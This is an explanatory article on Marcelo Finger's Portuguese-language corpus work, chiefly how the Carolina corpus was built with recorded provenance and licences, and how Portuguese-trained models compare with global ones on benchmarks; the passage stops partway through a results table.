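# Marcelo Finger's work on Portuguese-language corpora and language models

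## Marcelo Finger and the shortage of Portuguese language data

Marcelo Finger is a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo (USP) in Brazil. He works on natural language processing and has helped build corpora of Brazilian Portuguese for more than twenty years. A corpus is a collection of texts used to study a language or train a model. One of these corpora, Carolina, is open to anyone, and Finger's group has since trained language models on it. The work is relevant to the debate over whether Brazil needs its own language models or can rely on those of foreign companies. It also addresses a problem that Finger and four colleagues were already complaining about in 2003. They said that Portuguese lacked the basic corpora that researchers working on English took for granted, and that researchers kept many of the existing Portuguese ones to themselves.

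Finger is a full professor in the Department of Computer Science at USP's Institute of Mathematics and Statistics, according to Spira, a USP project on detecting respiratory insufficiency from audio recordings. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists his papers on ambiguous Portuguese words (2010), the grammar checker CoGrOO (2013), respiratory insufficiency in the speech of Brazilians during the COVID-19 pandemic (2021) and the complexity of Indigenous South American languages (2024). He is also one of three leaders of the Portuguese-language project at USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI).

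Finger's background in logic shows most clearly in *A Logical-Based Corpus for Cross-Lingual Evaluation* (2019). Language models were then scoring well on popular tests of inference, but there were signs that they could pass by exploiting simple patterns in the wording. Salvatore, Finger and Hirata wrote new tests in which a model had to detect contradictions that depended on "and" and "or", quantifiers such as "every", definite descriptions, or counting. BERT, a neural network from Google, generalised better than older designs on most of these forms and did worst on counting. The researchers also transferred training between English and Portuguese. Some of the skill seems to carry over, so Portuguese models may not need Portuguese text for everything.

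### How a language model acquires a language

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its ability in Portuguese depends on how training has set them. Before training, software splits the text into tokens. For most model builders, a token is a word or a piece of a word, but Carolina's developers count words separated by spaces, so token counts from different projects are not exactly comparable.

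Pre-training is the first and largest stage. It uses unlabelled text, in which nobody has marked the verbs or written out the right answers. *O papel dos dados no pré-treinamento de Grandes Modelos de Linguagem* (Carpi, Serras and colleagues, 2026), a textbook chapter that Finger co-wrote, describes the two usual exercises. The model either predicts the next token or fills in tokens that the training program has hidden at random.

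Given the words *o juiz negou o* ("the judge denied the"), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks the probability of the token that came next in the text, say *recurso* ("appeal"). The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.7 if the model gave *recurso* one chance in two and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more text. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar. According to Carpi and colleagues, the parameters come to hold word meanings and rules of syntax, along with the biases and knowledge of the world that the texts contain. The choice of texts therefore affects much more than spelling and grammar.

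Fine-tuning comes later and needs far less data. Developers train the model on examples of a particular task, such as product reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", to adapt its parameters to that task. But they have no control over the data used in earlier training.

Continued pre-training comes between these stages. It repeats the prediction exercise on new unlabelled text closer to the intended use, such as Portuguese text for a model pre-trained mostly in English. Carpi and colleagues warn that the model may lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The tokeniser, the software that cuts up the text, may also fit the new material badly. In their example, general tokenisers split *naloxona*, the drug naloxone, into four meaningless fragments, while a model with a biomedical vocabulary handles it as one token. They recommend adapting an existing model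 for most purposes. They estimate that starting from scratch takes at least a billion tokens, months of work and a cluster of graphics processors.

### Why Portuguese counts as low-resource

A low-resource language has little data and few tools for computer processing, however many people speak it. In *E agora, PLN?* ("And now, NLP?"), the closing chapter of a Brazilian textbook, Nunes cited an estimate of 260 million Portuguese speakers in 2022, making it the fourth most used language in the world. Yet the best systems came mostly from institutions outside the Portuguese-speaking world, which she attributed to history and economics. A version of the chapter updated in September 2025 (Nunes and Caseli, 2023) raised the number of speakers to about 300 million, or 3.7% of the world's population, and repeated her explanation.

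Website counts give a rough idea of the gap between English and Portuguese. *Languages used on the Internet*, a reference article that reproduces estimates by the survey service W3Techs, lists English at 49.3% of the top ten million websites on 3 December 2025 and Portuguese at 4.1%, or about twelve English sites for every Portuguese one. Site counts are a crude measure of the amount of text in each language, since a one-page shop counts as much as a newspaper archive.

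Still, Portuguese has 4.1% of the sites and 3.7% of the people, so its share of the web is about what one would expect from its number of speakers. It looks small mainly because English has such a large share. The case for calling Portuguese low-resource therefore has to rest on what data model builders can actually collect and use, since these figures don't support it.

Portuguese text corpora have grown a great deal. brWaC, a web corpus of Brazilian Portuguese from 2017, holds 2.68 billion tokens. GigaVerbo, presented in 2025, combines many existing corpora with duplicates removed and holds 200 billion tokens, according to Nunes and Caseli. Carpi and colleagues also list the Portuguese portion of HPLT, a multilingual collection drawn mostly from the Internet Archive and the web archive Common Crawl. It contains about 204 billion words without duplicates, and removing noisy material cuts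 that by more than a quarter, to about 146 billion.

Portuguese does have data, but these figures are still modest compared with those for English-centred training. Nunes reports that LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023, was pre-trained on 1.4 trillion words, seven times GigaVerbo's token count. Nunes and Caseli also complain that regional dialects, social variation and Brazil's Indigenous languages hardly appear in the corpora, and they count this among the causes of bias in the resulting systems. Portuguese could fairly be called "low-resource" when Finger started. In 2026 the shortage is much more of varied and well-documented text than of text overall.

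### Lacio-Web

Finger made an early attempt to remedy the shortage with Lacio-Web, a two-year project that USP researchers launched in early 2002 with money from CNPq, Brazil's national research council. In *The Lacio-Web Project*, Aluísio, Pinheiro, Finger, Nunes and a fifth author set out the plan after the first year. They pointed out that English had the Brown Corpus from 1964 and later the British National Corpus, while Portuguese, with some 200 million native speakers by their count, still lacked the basic resources. Most Brazilian corpora covered speech or served a single dictionary, and copyright kept some of them from the public.

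The group promised six corpora, free to download:

- Lacio-Ref, a general reference corpus of texts from 1900 onwards;
- Mac-Morpho, 1.1 million words from the 1994 issues of the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, with part-of-speech labels that people had checked by hand;
- a further portion of Lacio-Ref with automatic grammatical labels;
- Lacio-Dev, about 517,000 tokens of unrevised writing by students and university applicants, for testing grammar checkers;
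- Par-C, which paired 65 computer science abstracts in Portuguese with their English versions;
- Comp-C, technical, scientific and marketing texts on comparable subjects, with 300,000 words in each language.

They wanted lay readers to use the collection too, as a sort of extended dictionary with real examples.

The reason for making everything public was to let researchers test methods on the same material. If two researchers compare the same two methods, each on private data, and reach opposite conclusions, nobody can find out whether, perhaps, one method suits newspapers and the other legal texts. Aluísio and colleagues concluded that no result from a private corpus counts as definitively tested. Their reasoning is hard to fault, though this standard would rule out a good deal of published work.

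The group had hoped to save money by reusing an older USP collection of 35 million tokens, which its compilers had put together piecemeal for a grammar checker called ReGra. The collection turned out to be badly organized. The compilers had classified some texts by subject and others by genre, so a user looking for sports writing would find only part of it. They had also merged short articles into single files and lost details about them. Some texts had no record of author or publication. About 27 million tokens seemed worth keeping, but nobody had asked the copyright holders for permission, because the collection was only meant for in-house use.

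The group considered getting permission one of the hardest parts of building any corpus, and it took a great deal of correspondence. They adapted the letters that the British and American national corpora had used, and newspaper and magazine publishers were fairly willing to agree. A comparable project in Portugal had to scramble its newspaper texts, which ruled out several kinds of research. Lacio-Web aimed for whole texts, each with a header recording authorship, publication, genre, text type, medium and subject. Because the group had two years and no stock of texts of their own, they included the texts they could get permission for and left a properly balanced corpus for a later project.

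### The 2021 essay

By 2021, neural networks were learning from far more than 35 million tokens of raw text, and hand-made labels were no longer the starting point. Finger (2021) reviewed the field in *Inteligência Artificial e os rumos do processamento do português brasileiro*, an essay in the USP journal *Estudos Avançados* that he called a position paper. He follows Portuguese language processing from its beginnings to the boom in machine learning, discusses the technical, ethical and moral problems that came with the boom, and ends by insisting that the field cannot be separated from linguistics.

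He makes that last claim because language processing deals with what to do and how to do it, and doesn't explain the whys of language. In the passage that Spira quotes, Finger calls linguistics fundamental to understanding language. The essay also cites a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning. Citing the paper doesn't show that Finger agrees with it, but he plainly had that dispute in mind.

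The most advanced systems the essay cites are OpenAI's GPT-3 and BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. Both were introduced in 2020, and newer models far surpass them. Low estimates of what such models can capture are also outdated, and researchers close to Finger have changed their views. In the 2023 edition of her chapter, Nunes thought language processing might well hit a limit that no technical advance could remove. Nunes and Caseli dropped that sentence when they revised the text, and they now write that current systems outperform people in some settings. Carpi and colleagues, including Finger, now write that models approximate both the grammar of a language and a "grammar of the world". They credit the models with much more than Bender and Koller did, though whether this amounts to understanding is still debatable.

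Another of Finger's 2021 essays discusses what companies really get when they buy artificial intelligence. According to the summary by Cozman, Plonski and Neri (2021) in *Inteligência Artificial*, the collection in which it appeared, the essay starts from the premise that an AI system is necessarily tied to its field of application. General-purpose models have since made that premise outdated, although Nunes and Caseli still expect a model trained on a single field to do better within it.

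The claim about the whys of language has held up. A model can write faultless Portuguese without making it clear why Portuguese works as it does, because what it has learned is spread across numerical parameters and not written down as rules. Linguistics is also still useful in practice. Carpi and colleagues use linguists' distinctions between register (the situation, such as a courtroom or a bar), genre (a letter, a recipe) and style to argue for variety in the pre-training text. They argue that fine-tuning a model to draft legal petitions will probably not be enough if legal Portuguese was missing from pre-training, because the differences between such varieties are too subtle and too widespread to add during fine-tuning.

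### C4AI and the NLP2 project

Lacio-Web had two years of funding, while the effort that followed at C4AI has much larger backing. According to Swissnex, FAPESP, the research foundation of the state of São Paulo, set up the centre at USP with IBM. Both sponsor its Portuguese project, NLP2. IBM, an American company, thus helps pay for work that others later cited in arguments about Brazil's dependence on foreign technology.

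Finger leads NLP2 with Thiago Pardo and Sandra Aluísio, the first author of the Lacio-Web paper. According to C4AI, NLP2 aims to bring Portuguese processing up to the world state of the art and move the language out of the low-resource group. Measured by volume of text, collections like GigaVerbo have brought Portuguese much closer to that goal, but NLP2 mainly seeks resources that a web crawl does not provide, such as checked annotations, transcribed speech and working tools.

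The project has three branches, which C4AI calls POeTiSA, TaRSila and Carolina. POeTiSA's researchers label the syntax of sentences in a corpus called Portinari and build software that labels new sentences automatically. They use Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme shared by many languages. TaRSila deals with speech, and its corpus, CORAA, pairs audio recordings with hand-checked transcriptions. Developers can use it to train systems that recognise or synthesise spoken Brazilian Portuguese.

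Carolina supplies text for language modelling. C4AI describes it as a "mothership" for the other corpora and plans to add to it CORAA's transcriptions, the unlabelled texts behind Portinari, and material from any corpora the centre builds later.

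## How the Carolina corpus was built, and why origin came before size

Work on Carolina began at USP in September 2020. The team wanted more than a billion tokens of Brazilian Portuguese dating from 1970 or later, for both linguists and people training language models. Finger's team decided to find out first where each text came from and whether they could legally share it, instead of following the usual method of collecting as much of the web as possible and cleaning it up afterwards. Much of Carolina's value comes from that decision, as do its small size and lopsided contents.

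*Building Carolina* (Finger, Paixão de Sousa and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the project. It credits Finger with conception, project administration, funding, resources and supervision. Three language specialists share the credit for conception and have sole credit for methodology: Maria Clara Paixão de Sousa and Vanessa Martins do Monte of USP, and Cristiane Namiuti of the State University of Southwestern Bahia. Other team members wrote the software. So Finger runs the project, but it is at least as much the work of linguists and philologists.

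### Collect first, filter later

brWaC, the 2017 web corpus, is a good example of the usual approach. According to Finger and colleagues, its builders sent random pairs of words to a search engine, used the results as starting points for a crawler, and collected pages for 24 hours. They then cleaned the pages, removed duplicates and added linguistic labels. They threw away about 95% of the documents and still had 2.68 billion tokens.

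Later corpora are far larger. Lira, Cação and colleagues gathered 15.1 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, for *Aroeira*, a project at the bank Itaú-Unibanco. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian language-model company, extracted 120 billion tokens from Common Crawl in 2025 for its corpus ClassiCC-PT. GigaVerbo has 200 billion. *NorBERTo* (2026) introduced Aurora-PT, which has 331 billion tokens, and described it as the largest openly available Portuguese-only corpus.

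There is a strong case for working this way because it is cheap and produces the quantity of text that large models need. A crawler also picks up forum arguments, recipes and football talk that a committee wouldn't think to request. Linguists benefit too, because rare constructions turn up only in very large collections.

The weakness is in the filtering. Nobody can read millions of documents, so builders rely on rules and classifiers. Carpi and colleagues describe how these fail. A filter against short lines removes songs and poems. A list of banned words can remove legitimate legal and medical texts, or writing by LGBT people, and Aroeira's builders discarded a whole document if it contained a listed term. A classifier meant to recognise Portuguese may reject regional writing if its training data included none. Filtering may therefore reduce the variety of a crawl.

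Finger and colleagues had a different objection to brWaC, which was that a user can't easily find out what is in the corpus or who owns it. Its builders published categories for only the 100 most frequent websites, and the full list of addresses is hard to obtain.

### From a court's website to the corpus

The team calls its method WaC-wiPT, for "Web as Corpus with Provenance and Typology". *Carolina's Methodology* (Sturzeneker, Crespo et al., 2022) described it shortly before the first release. The method is easiest to follow through an example, such as a ruling by Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.

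The team starts by surveying websites, which it sorts into broad types. The ruling belongs to "judicial branch", and the other types are legislative branch, datasets and other corpora, public domain works, wikis, university domains, journalistic texts and social media. These types describe the source more than the writing itself. For each site, the team looks up the licence, the directory layout, and any information about authors and dates. It gives priority to sites with open data and many files.

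The team then verifies that the licence allows derivative works. It downloads only open-access texts, and it would exclude the ruling if the court's terms did not allow derivative works.

The team copies entire sites where it can, using the free download program Wget, and keeps the copies in case the sites disappear. These copies make up an unpublished "Raw Corpus" of 1,779 gigabytes and about 124 billion tokens. The Supreme Court's site was more difficult, and the team had to write some programs that worked out addresses from the pattern of the file names and others that clicked through the pages. Jackson José de Souza, who had built a similar tool for his master's degree at USP, donated a large batch of court documents.

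Another program extracts the text by removing page markup and other material that is not content, then checks the language and length of what remains. The team also excludes anything from before 1970. In the first test, court material shrank from 2.54 billion words to 192 million, and wikis from 89.7 billion to 666 million. The raw figures include media files and material outside the project's scope, so most of what was removed was probably never usable text. Carolina also needs a lot of filtering, but it helps that its builders have already studied the sites they are filtering.

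Sturzeneker and colleagues then inspected a random sample of 590 files. The program had cut too much from some and too little from others, and the team decided to keep human inspection for later versions.

The team next deals with duplicates, a particular problem in court documents because rulings reuse standard wording. A tool called Onion measures how much of each text appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the team records this as an "originality" score. Finger and colleagues describe version 1.3 as deduplicated, but repetition clearly remained in version 2.0. When the centre made a smaller, deduplicated selection from that version, described in C4AI's *Subcorpora Carolina*, it had to set Onion's tolerance for repetition at 0.8 to keep enough legal texts, though it could use 0 for legislative texts. Some repetition may be useful, since Carpi and colleagues cite evidence that it helps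 models learn. Carpi and Finger (2026), in *FlexQwen*, have since drawn a training set called Carolina Originality from the corpus.

Finally, the ruling gets a header in the format of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), an international standard for describing texts. The header must give:

- the source address, and the institution responsible for the document;
- the licence, with a link to its terms;
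- the dates of download and extraction, and the people who did the work;
- the type, the file format, the number of tokens and the originality score.

The fields for a document's author, date and regional origin are optional, because the team can't fill them in automatically for two million texts. To save work, the team enters shared details for a batch of files at once, so a mistake can affect every text in the batch.

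### What the record is good for

Suppose a model trained on Carolina associates one neighbourhood with crime. A researcher could search the corpus for the neighbourhood's name, read the headers of the matching texts, and find that nearly all of them are criminal rulings from a single court's website. She could then retrain the model without those rulings and see whether the association weakens. This would be much harder with a web crawl that had not kept the address of each page.

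The header only identifies a possible cause, though, and she needs the second training run to test it. Deleting the rulings from the corpus also doesn't change models already trained on them. Because recording regional origin is optional, it would be much harder to find out whether the corpus as a whole favours São Paulo over the Northeast.

Almost a quarter of version 1.3 consists of datasets compiled by other people. The address for a text from one of these may lead only to the dataset, and tracing the text further depends on how well the dataset's compilers kept records.

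The copyright argument is stronger. Finger and colleagues point out that Brazilian law protects a work from the moment someone creates it, and that putting it online doesn't waive that protection. If a rights holder complained about the ruling or any other text, the team could find it by its header and remove it. Carpi and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how society will settle the dispute over training data. They advise recording the source and licence now so that developers can remove material later if they have to, which is sound advice whichever way the courts decide.

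Other compilers have tried to get around copyright by damaging the texts. In the Corpus do Português, a collection from two American universities, the compilers relied on the American doctrine of fair use and replaced ten words in every 200 with "@". Finger and colleagues doubt that such methods are legally safe in every country. They also object that fragmented texts lose the links between sentences, which linguists and language models need. Carolina's texts are complete or nearly complete, as Lacio-Web's were meant to be.

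According to Carolina Corpus' *Documentation*, the licences of these open texts range from public domain to ones that restrict commercial use, and users have to observe each of them. A company would need to select texts by licence before training a product on them, which it can do using the headers.

The team claims a little too much about personal data. Finger and colleagues write that they avoided random crawling partly to comply with the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. But a court ruling can name the people in the case, and someone still has to anonymise it even when the source is known. Carpi and colleagues say more carefully that a known source makes it easier to work out what anonymisation a text needs.

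They also have a newer worry about text written by AI. They cite an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, in which models trained over several cycles on the output of earlier models made more and more errors and eventually produced nonsense. An ordinary crawl still contains plenty of human writing, so training on one should do less harm. To be safe, a corpus builder could keep only texts from before 2022, but in Carolina this is possible only for texts whose headers include a date.

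Other Brazilian developers vary in how much they disclose. *Manacá-1B* (2026) introduced a model trained on 20.1 billion openly licensed tokens. Its developers deliberately kept the corpus small for the sake of provenance and stored the source of each portion with the text. Yet 73% of the corpus is general web text, mostly a selection from GigaVerbo, and an open licence on a compilation doesn't by itself clear the rights to the pages in it. By contrast, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) lists Amadeus-Verbo, a family of Brazilian models that anyone can download, although its developers have not disclosed what Portuguese text they used.

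Carolina is a corpus of Brazilian Portuguese, and nearly all of its text comes from wikis, existing datasets, courts and legislatures. *NorBERTo* wrongly describes it as a corpus of informal language and internet slang in European Portuguese, despite Carolina's documentation.

### Versions and sizes

The team named the first series of releases Ada and the second Bea. The corpus is named in honour of Carolina Michaëlis de Vasconcelos, a German-born philologist who in 1911 became the first woman appointed professor at the Faculty of Letters in Lisbon.

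| Version | Date | Texts | Tokens | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ada | March 2022 | 1,745,234 | 653,346,569 | 39.23 |
| 1.1 Ada | April 2022 | 1,745,187 | 653,322,577 | 7.2 |
| 1.2 Ada | March 2023 | 2,107,045 | 823,198,893 | 11.36 |
| 1.3 Ada | October 2024 | 2,076,205 | 802,146,069 | 11.16 |
| 2.0 Bea | current by April 2026 | about 2.1 million | 1.2 or 1.3 billion | 15 (version 2.0.1) |

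Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the files shrank by more than 80% while the number of tokens barely changed, so file size is a poor measure of how much text a version contains. Version 1.3 is slightly smaller than 1.2. Finger and colleagues mention only "few updates or corrections" between the Ada versions.

The size of Bea is uncertain. Carpi and colleagues give 1.2 billion tokens in one part of their chapter and 1.3 billion in another, and their slides from May 2026 repeat the higher figure. The Carolina Corpus website doesn't resolve the difference, because its front page still presents version 1.2 as the current one. The *Dataset Card for Corpus Carolina*, by LaViHD, the USP digital humanities laboratory that develops the corpus, lists 2,108,999 texts in version 2.0.1 but no token count.

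It does give the size of each type in gigabytes, though, which allows a rough estimate. In version 1.3, court and legislative texts took up nearly 8 bytes per word, including headers. If each type still takes the same space per word, version 2.0.1 has a little under 1.3 billion words, so the higher figure is probably right.

Carolina's token counts aren't directly comparable with those of every other corpus, because Carolina counts whole words, while *Manacá-1B* reports tokens estimated at four characters each. If a Portuguese word and the space after it average six characters, the second method gives about one and a half times as many tokens for the same text. That matters when comparing corpora of similar size, but it is too small a difference to explain why GigaVerbo has about 150 times as many tokens as Bea. Bea is barely above the billion tokens that Carpi and colleagues consider the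 minimum for training a model from scratch. Mello, Finger and colleagues (2024), in *PeLLE*, nevertheless trained a family of models on Carolina.

### Wikis, courts and no newspapers

Finger and colleagues break down the 802,146,069 words of version 1.3 by broad type:

| Broad type | Texts | Words | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikis | 957,501 | 403,318,776 | 50.3% |
| Datasets and other corpora | 1,074,032 | 196,524,339 | 24.5% |
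| Judicial branch | 40,398 | 196,228,167 | 24.5% |
| Legislative branch | 13 | 3,162,474 | 0.4% |
| Social media | 3,294 | 1,231,881 | 0.2% |
| University domains | 941 | 1,078,967 | 0.1% |
| Public domain works | 26 | 601,465 | 0.1% |
| Journalistic texts | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Three types of text account for over 99% of the words. Court documents make up 2% of the texts but almost a quarter of the words, because they average nearly 4,900 words each, while wiki texts average about 420.

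The licence rule explains most of this. Wikis and courts publish large amounts of text that the team may share, while newspapers hold the copyright to theirs. The corpus also starts in 1970, which excludes most books old enough to be out of copyright. *Manacá-1B* used similar sources, legal and legislative documents and the Portuguese Wikipedia, for the part of its corpus that did not come from GigaVerbo.

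The types in the corpus refer to where the team found a text, so the zero for journalism means that no text was collected directly from newspapers and magazines. C4AI's balanced selection from Bea still includes about 60 million tokens that the team classifies as journalistic by subject area, which presumably came from existing datasets or wikis.

On the Carolina Corpus website, the team concedes that the 1.x versions are not balanced by origin or type. Finger and colleagues attribute this to their insistence on provenance. They say they would rather wait for the right licences than give up on it, and they were still requesting permission from copyright holders when they wrote. Lacio-Web had found newspaper and magazine publishers fairly willing to agree two decades earlier, so Carolina may still get such permissions. Meanwhile, it lacks the variety that Carpi and colleagues want for pre-training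 language models, with many judicial texts but very little casual conversation. They admit that open licences and linguistic diversity are hard to combine. The speech transcriptions planned for the corpus would help, since the centre's researchers make those themselves.

Bea is larger but has much the same problem, because its added volume came from another branch of government. Legislative texts grew from 0.025 to 4.2 gigabytes and, by the same rough estimate as before, now make up about 40% of the words. The numbers of wiki and dataset texts did not change, and LaViHD's list of types no longer includes journalism.

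For users who want a balanced corpus, C4AI made a selection called Carol·B, with about 60.2 million tokens from each of the six largest subject areas: legislative, instructional, entertainment, journalistic, juridical and virtual forum. But it has only 361 million tokens, less than a third of Bea.

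## Do models trained on Portuguese work better?

Developers of Brazilian models often say that systems trained mainly in English work less well for Brazilians. *The Bode Family of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes models' weaker performance in Brazilian Portuguese to training mainly on English. The University of Bonn's *Researchers develop a ChatGPT for Portuguese* (2026) says that models like ChatGPT perform significantly worse in Portuguese than in English.

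This claim combines a complaint about accuracy with one about bias. A model may miss a diagnosis in Portuguese that it would have made in English. Even a model that gets its facts right may be biased, knowing little of Brazilian culture or treating the speech of the Northeast as a mistake.

A global model that is five points less accurate in Portuguese may still beat every Brazilian model, so even a real accuracy gap doesn't show that Brazil needs its own.

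### PeLLE

In March 2024, Finger's group tested whether training on Portuguese helps, using PeLLE, a family of three encoders. An encoder turns a text into numbers, which a small added layer uses to classify or score the text. Encoders are useful for sorting documents but not for conversation.

Mello and colleagues trained all three on Carolina 1.2, about 823 million words, by having them fill in hidden tokens:

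- pPeLLE started from scratch, with Google's BERT design as refined in a model called RoBERTa and a new vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces;
- xPeLLE started from XLM-R, an existing model of 100 languages;
- mPeLLE started from mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, which covers 104 languages.

The main Brazilian alternatives to PeLLE were BERTimbau and Albertina, which were trained on brWaC. Mello and colleagues point out that brWaC is for research only, and they consider models trained on it unsuitable for commercial use. PeLLE was built partly to find out what a model would lose if it were trained only on openly licensed text.

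They fine-tuned each model on several tasks. In ASSIN and ASSIN 2, the model predicted whether one sentence follows from another and how similar the two are in meaning. HateBR contains 7,000 Instagram comments, and the model predicted whether a comment was offensive, and the kind and severity of the offence. The last task was to sort rulings of the TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, into 24 types. A perfect score on every task is 1.

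| Model | Sentence pairs (average) | Offensive or not | Kind of offence | Severity | Audit rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertina Large | 0.888 | – | – | – | – |
| BERTimbau Large | 0.863 | – | – | – | – |
| BERTimbau Base | 0.856 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Albertina Base | 0.843 (one score missing) | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| xPeLLE | 0.832 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R Base | 0.827 | – | – | – | – |
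| pPeLLE | 0.818 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| mBERT | 0.814 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| mPeLLE | 0.804 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The most informative comparison is between mBERT and mPeLLE, because mPeLLE is mBERT with further training on Carolina. This training raised the score on audit rulings from 0.72 to 0.81. It also raised the score on kinds of offence from 0.39 to 0.49, although hardly any of Carolina comes from social media. It slightly lowered the score on sentence pairs.

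The larger models did clearly better on sentence pairs. On audit rulings, pPeLLE tied for first with Albertina, though it was trained on less than a third as much text. Mello and colleagues suggest that Carolina's many legal documents helped, but they want more tests on legal text before claiming this.

They also conclude that a small, well-curated corpus can produce better models than a large one, citing Albertina's mediocre results on HateBR. That doesn't follow, because BERTimbau was trained on the same brWaC text as Albertina and scored 0.09 higher on severity, so something other than the corpus must explain Albertina's score. Many of the margins are also tiny. The HateBR test set had 700 comments, so a difference of 0.01 on the offensive-or-not task is about seven comments.

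PeLLE does show that using openly licensed text reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. That was a useful result in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the much larger generative models that most people now use. Encoders have also advanced, although *BERTomelo* (2026) notes that developers still use BERTimbau widely and that Brazilian encoders can't handle texts as long as encoders for other languages can.

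*MTEB-BR* (2026) compared 93 models that turn texts into numbers for search and similar uses, on 22 tasks with no machine-translated material. A Gemini model scored highest overall. Portuguese-specific encoders did poorly at retrieving documents, which the study attributes to their training tasks and subject matter rather than to the language. It also found that a model's rank on the global leaderboard only moderately predicted its rank in Portuguese. One model came third globally and 49th in Portuguese. Developers therefore need Portuguese tests even if they choose a foreign model.

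### When to train from scratch

The advice that Finger co-wrote two years after PeLLE is cautious about building new models. Carpi and colleagues would usually fine-tune an existing model, sometimes after continued pre-training. They would train from scratch if:

- the field's vocabulary is so specialised that existing tokenisers break up its terms;
- the model has to run on weaker hardware than existing models need;
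- the task needs a new architecture or a new training exercise;
- fine-tuned models keep failing in cases that matter.

Carpi and colleagues' main example is PubMedBERT, an encoder trained only on biomedical literature. It outperformed both general models and general models further pre-trained on biomedical text. They explain that general knowledge can hurt a model's performance in a specialised field, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

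PeLLE's results are reasonably consistent with this advice. Carolina 1.2 fell short of the recommended minimum of a billion tokens, and pPeLLE did no better overall than the two models that started from multilingual ones.

Part of Carpi and colleagues' guidance already looks dated. They give the need for complex medical, legal or mathematical knowledge as a reason to start from scratch, but general-purpose models now beat Brazilian specialists at drafting legal documents, as the results below show. They support the general point with a 2022 study in which fine-tuned models struggled with logical operations, but that study was about answering questions on images.

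The chapter's case for including varieties such as legal Portuguese in pre-training is stronger, and Carpi and colleagues support it with two studies. In 2014, Sardinha and two colleagues found that registers of Brazilian Portuguese vary along six dimensions, involving features such as pronouns, prepositions and classes of verb. In 2024, Serras, Finger and eight colleagues studied Carolina's discourse domains, the spheres in which texts circulate, such as academic or commercial life. They compared how morphological, syntactic and semantic properties were distributed across the domains, one property at a time. The domains overlapped heavily, but several properties still distinguished them statistically.

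So a model has to learn many slight differences in frequency, which takes a lot of text. But both studies measured texts, not models, and neither shows that later training would fail to teach these differences. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their pre-training included legal text, then fine-tune both to draft petitions.

The nearest thing to such evidence comes from Maritaca AI, whose Sabiá models are the best-known Brazilian ones. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) describe continuing the pre-training of an existing general model on Portuguese and Brazilian legal text. They call the legal text essential to the model's later performance on legal tasks, but they publish no comparison with a model trained without it. If they are right, a variety of Portuguese must appear in pre-training, but developers can add it by continuing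 to pre-train somebody else's model.

### What Portuguese training adds

Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *PoETa v2*, ran more than 20 models on 44 tasks in Portuguese. Twelve tasks were Portuguese originals, such as university entrance exams and questions about proverbs, and the rest were translations from English. To combine different kinds of task, they rescaled each score:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) / (maximum score − score from guessing)

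A model that gets 70% on a test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, therefore scores 45/75, or 60 out of 100.

Models did one group of tasks in both languages and scored 3.5 points lower in Portuguese on average. The gap was 5.1 points for models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and 3.8 for open models with 10 billion or more. The 3.8 figure seems to add leads in Portuguese to the gap instead of subtracting them. With leads subtracted, the four large open models scored about 3 points lower in Portuguese on average, mostly because of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Imperfect translation may account for some of the rest.

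Almeida and colleagues also measured what continued pre-training in Portuguese adds. The first Sabiá was the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, trained on another 10 billion tokens of Portuguese. It scored 32.4, against 19.9 for Llama 1, which had been trained on very little Portuguese. Curió 7B, built from Llama 2 with ten times as much extra Portuguese, improved on it by only 5.3 points, from 29.5 to 34.8. Llama 2 was already about as good in Portuguese as in English, so it had less room to improve. Curió 7B gained 10.9 points on questions about Brazil but lost more than 2 points each in mathematics and code.

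These gains are real but far smaller than the gain from using a newer general model. The version of Qwen 2.5 with the same number of parameters as Curió 7B scored 63.7 without any special adaptation to Portuguese.

A team at the University of Bonn trained the first Tucano models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens from GigaVerbo. The largest had 2.4 billion parameters. Almeida and colleagues reported the results for these models separately because they behaved differently from the rest, probably from too little training. For the second generation, the Bonn team used about 320 billion tokens of Portuguese and 9.3 billion tokens of synthetic text, and built some of the models by continuing to train existing ones.

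The University of Bonn says that the project that produced Tucano 2 had a budget of €10,000 and that the models outperform much larger multilingual systems. *Tucano 2 Cool* claims only that they outperform multilingual models of similar size. That is still impressive for the money, but it hardly supports the university's statement that GigaVerbo has closed the gap between Portuguese and English.

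### Brazilian models against the best global ones

In 2025 the leading Brazilian model was close behind the leading American ones. Assis, Freitas and Paes (2025), in *Exploring Brazil's LLM Fauna*, compared six Brazilian models with OpenAI's GPT-4o at summarising texts, simplifying them and answering questions in full sentences. They used automatic measures, another language model and human evaluators to judge the results. GPT-4o did best, Sabiá-3 followed closely, and Tucano stood out for needing little computing power. On *PoETa v2*, Sabiá-3 scored 72.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 76.2.

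Laitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2026 with Sabiá-4 and the leading global models of the time. Their tests included 13 Brazilian exams held after the cutoff date for Sabiá-4's training data, among them the national school-leaving exam and the first stage of the bar exam. "High" in the table means the model reasoned more before it answered.

| Test | Sabiá-4 | GPT-5.2 (instant) | GPT-5.2 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro (high) |
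|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 multiple-choice exams (%) | 86.6 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
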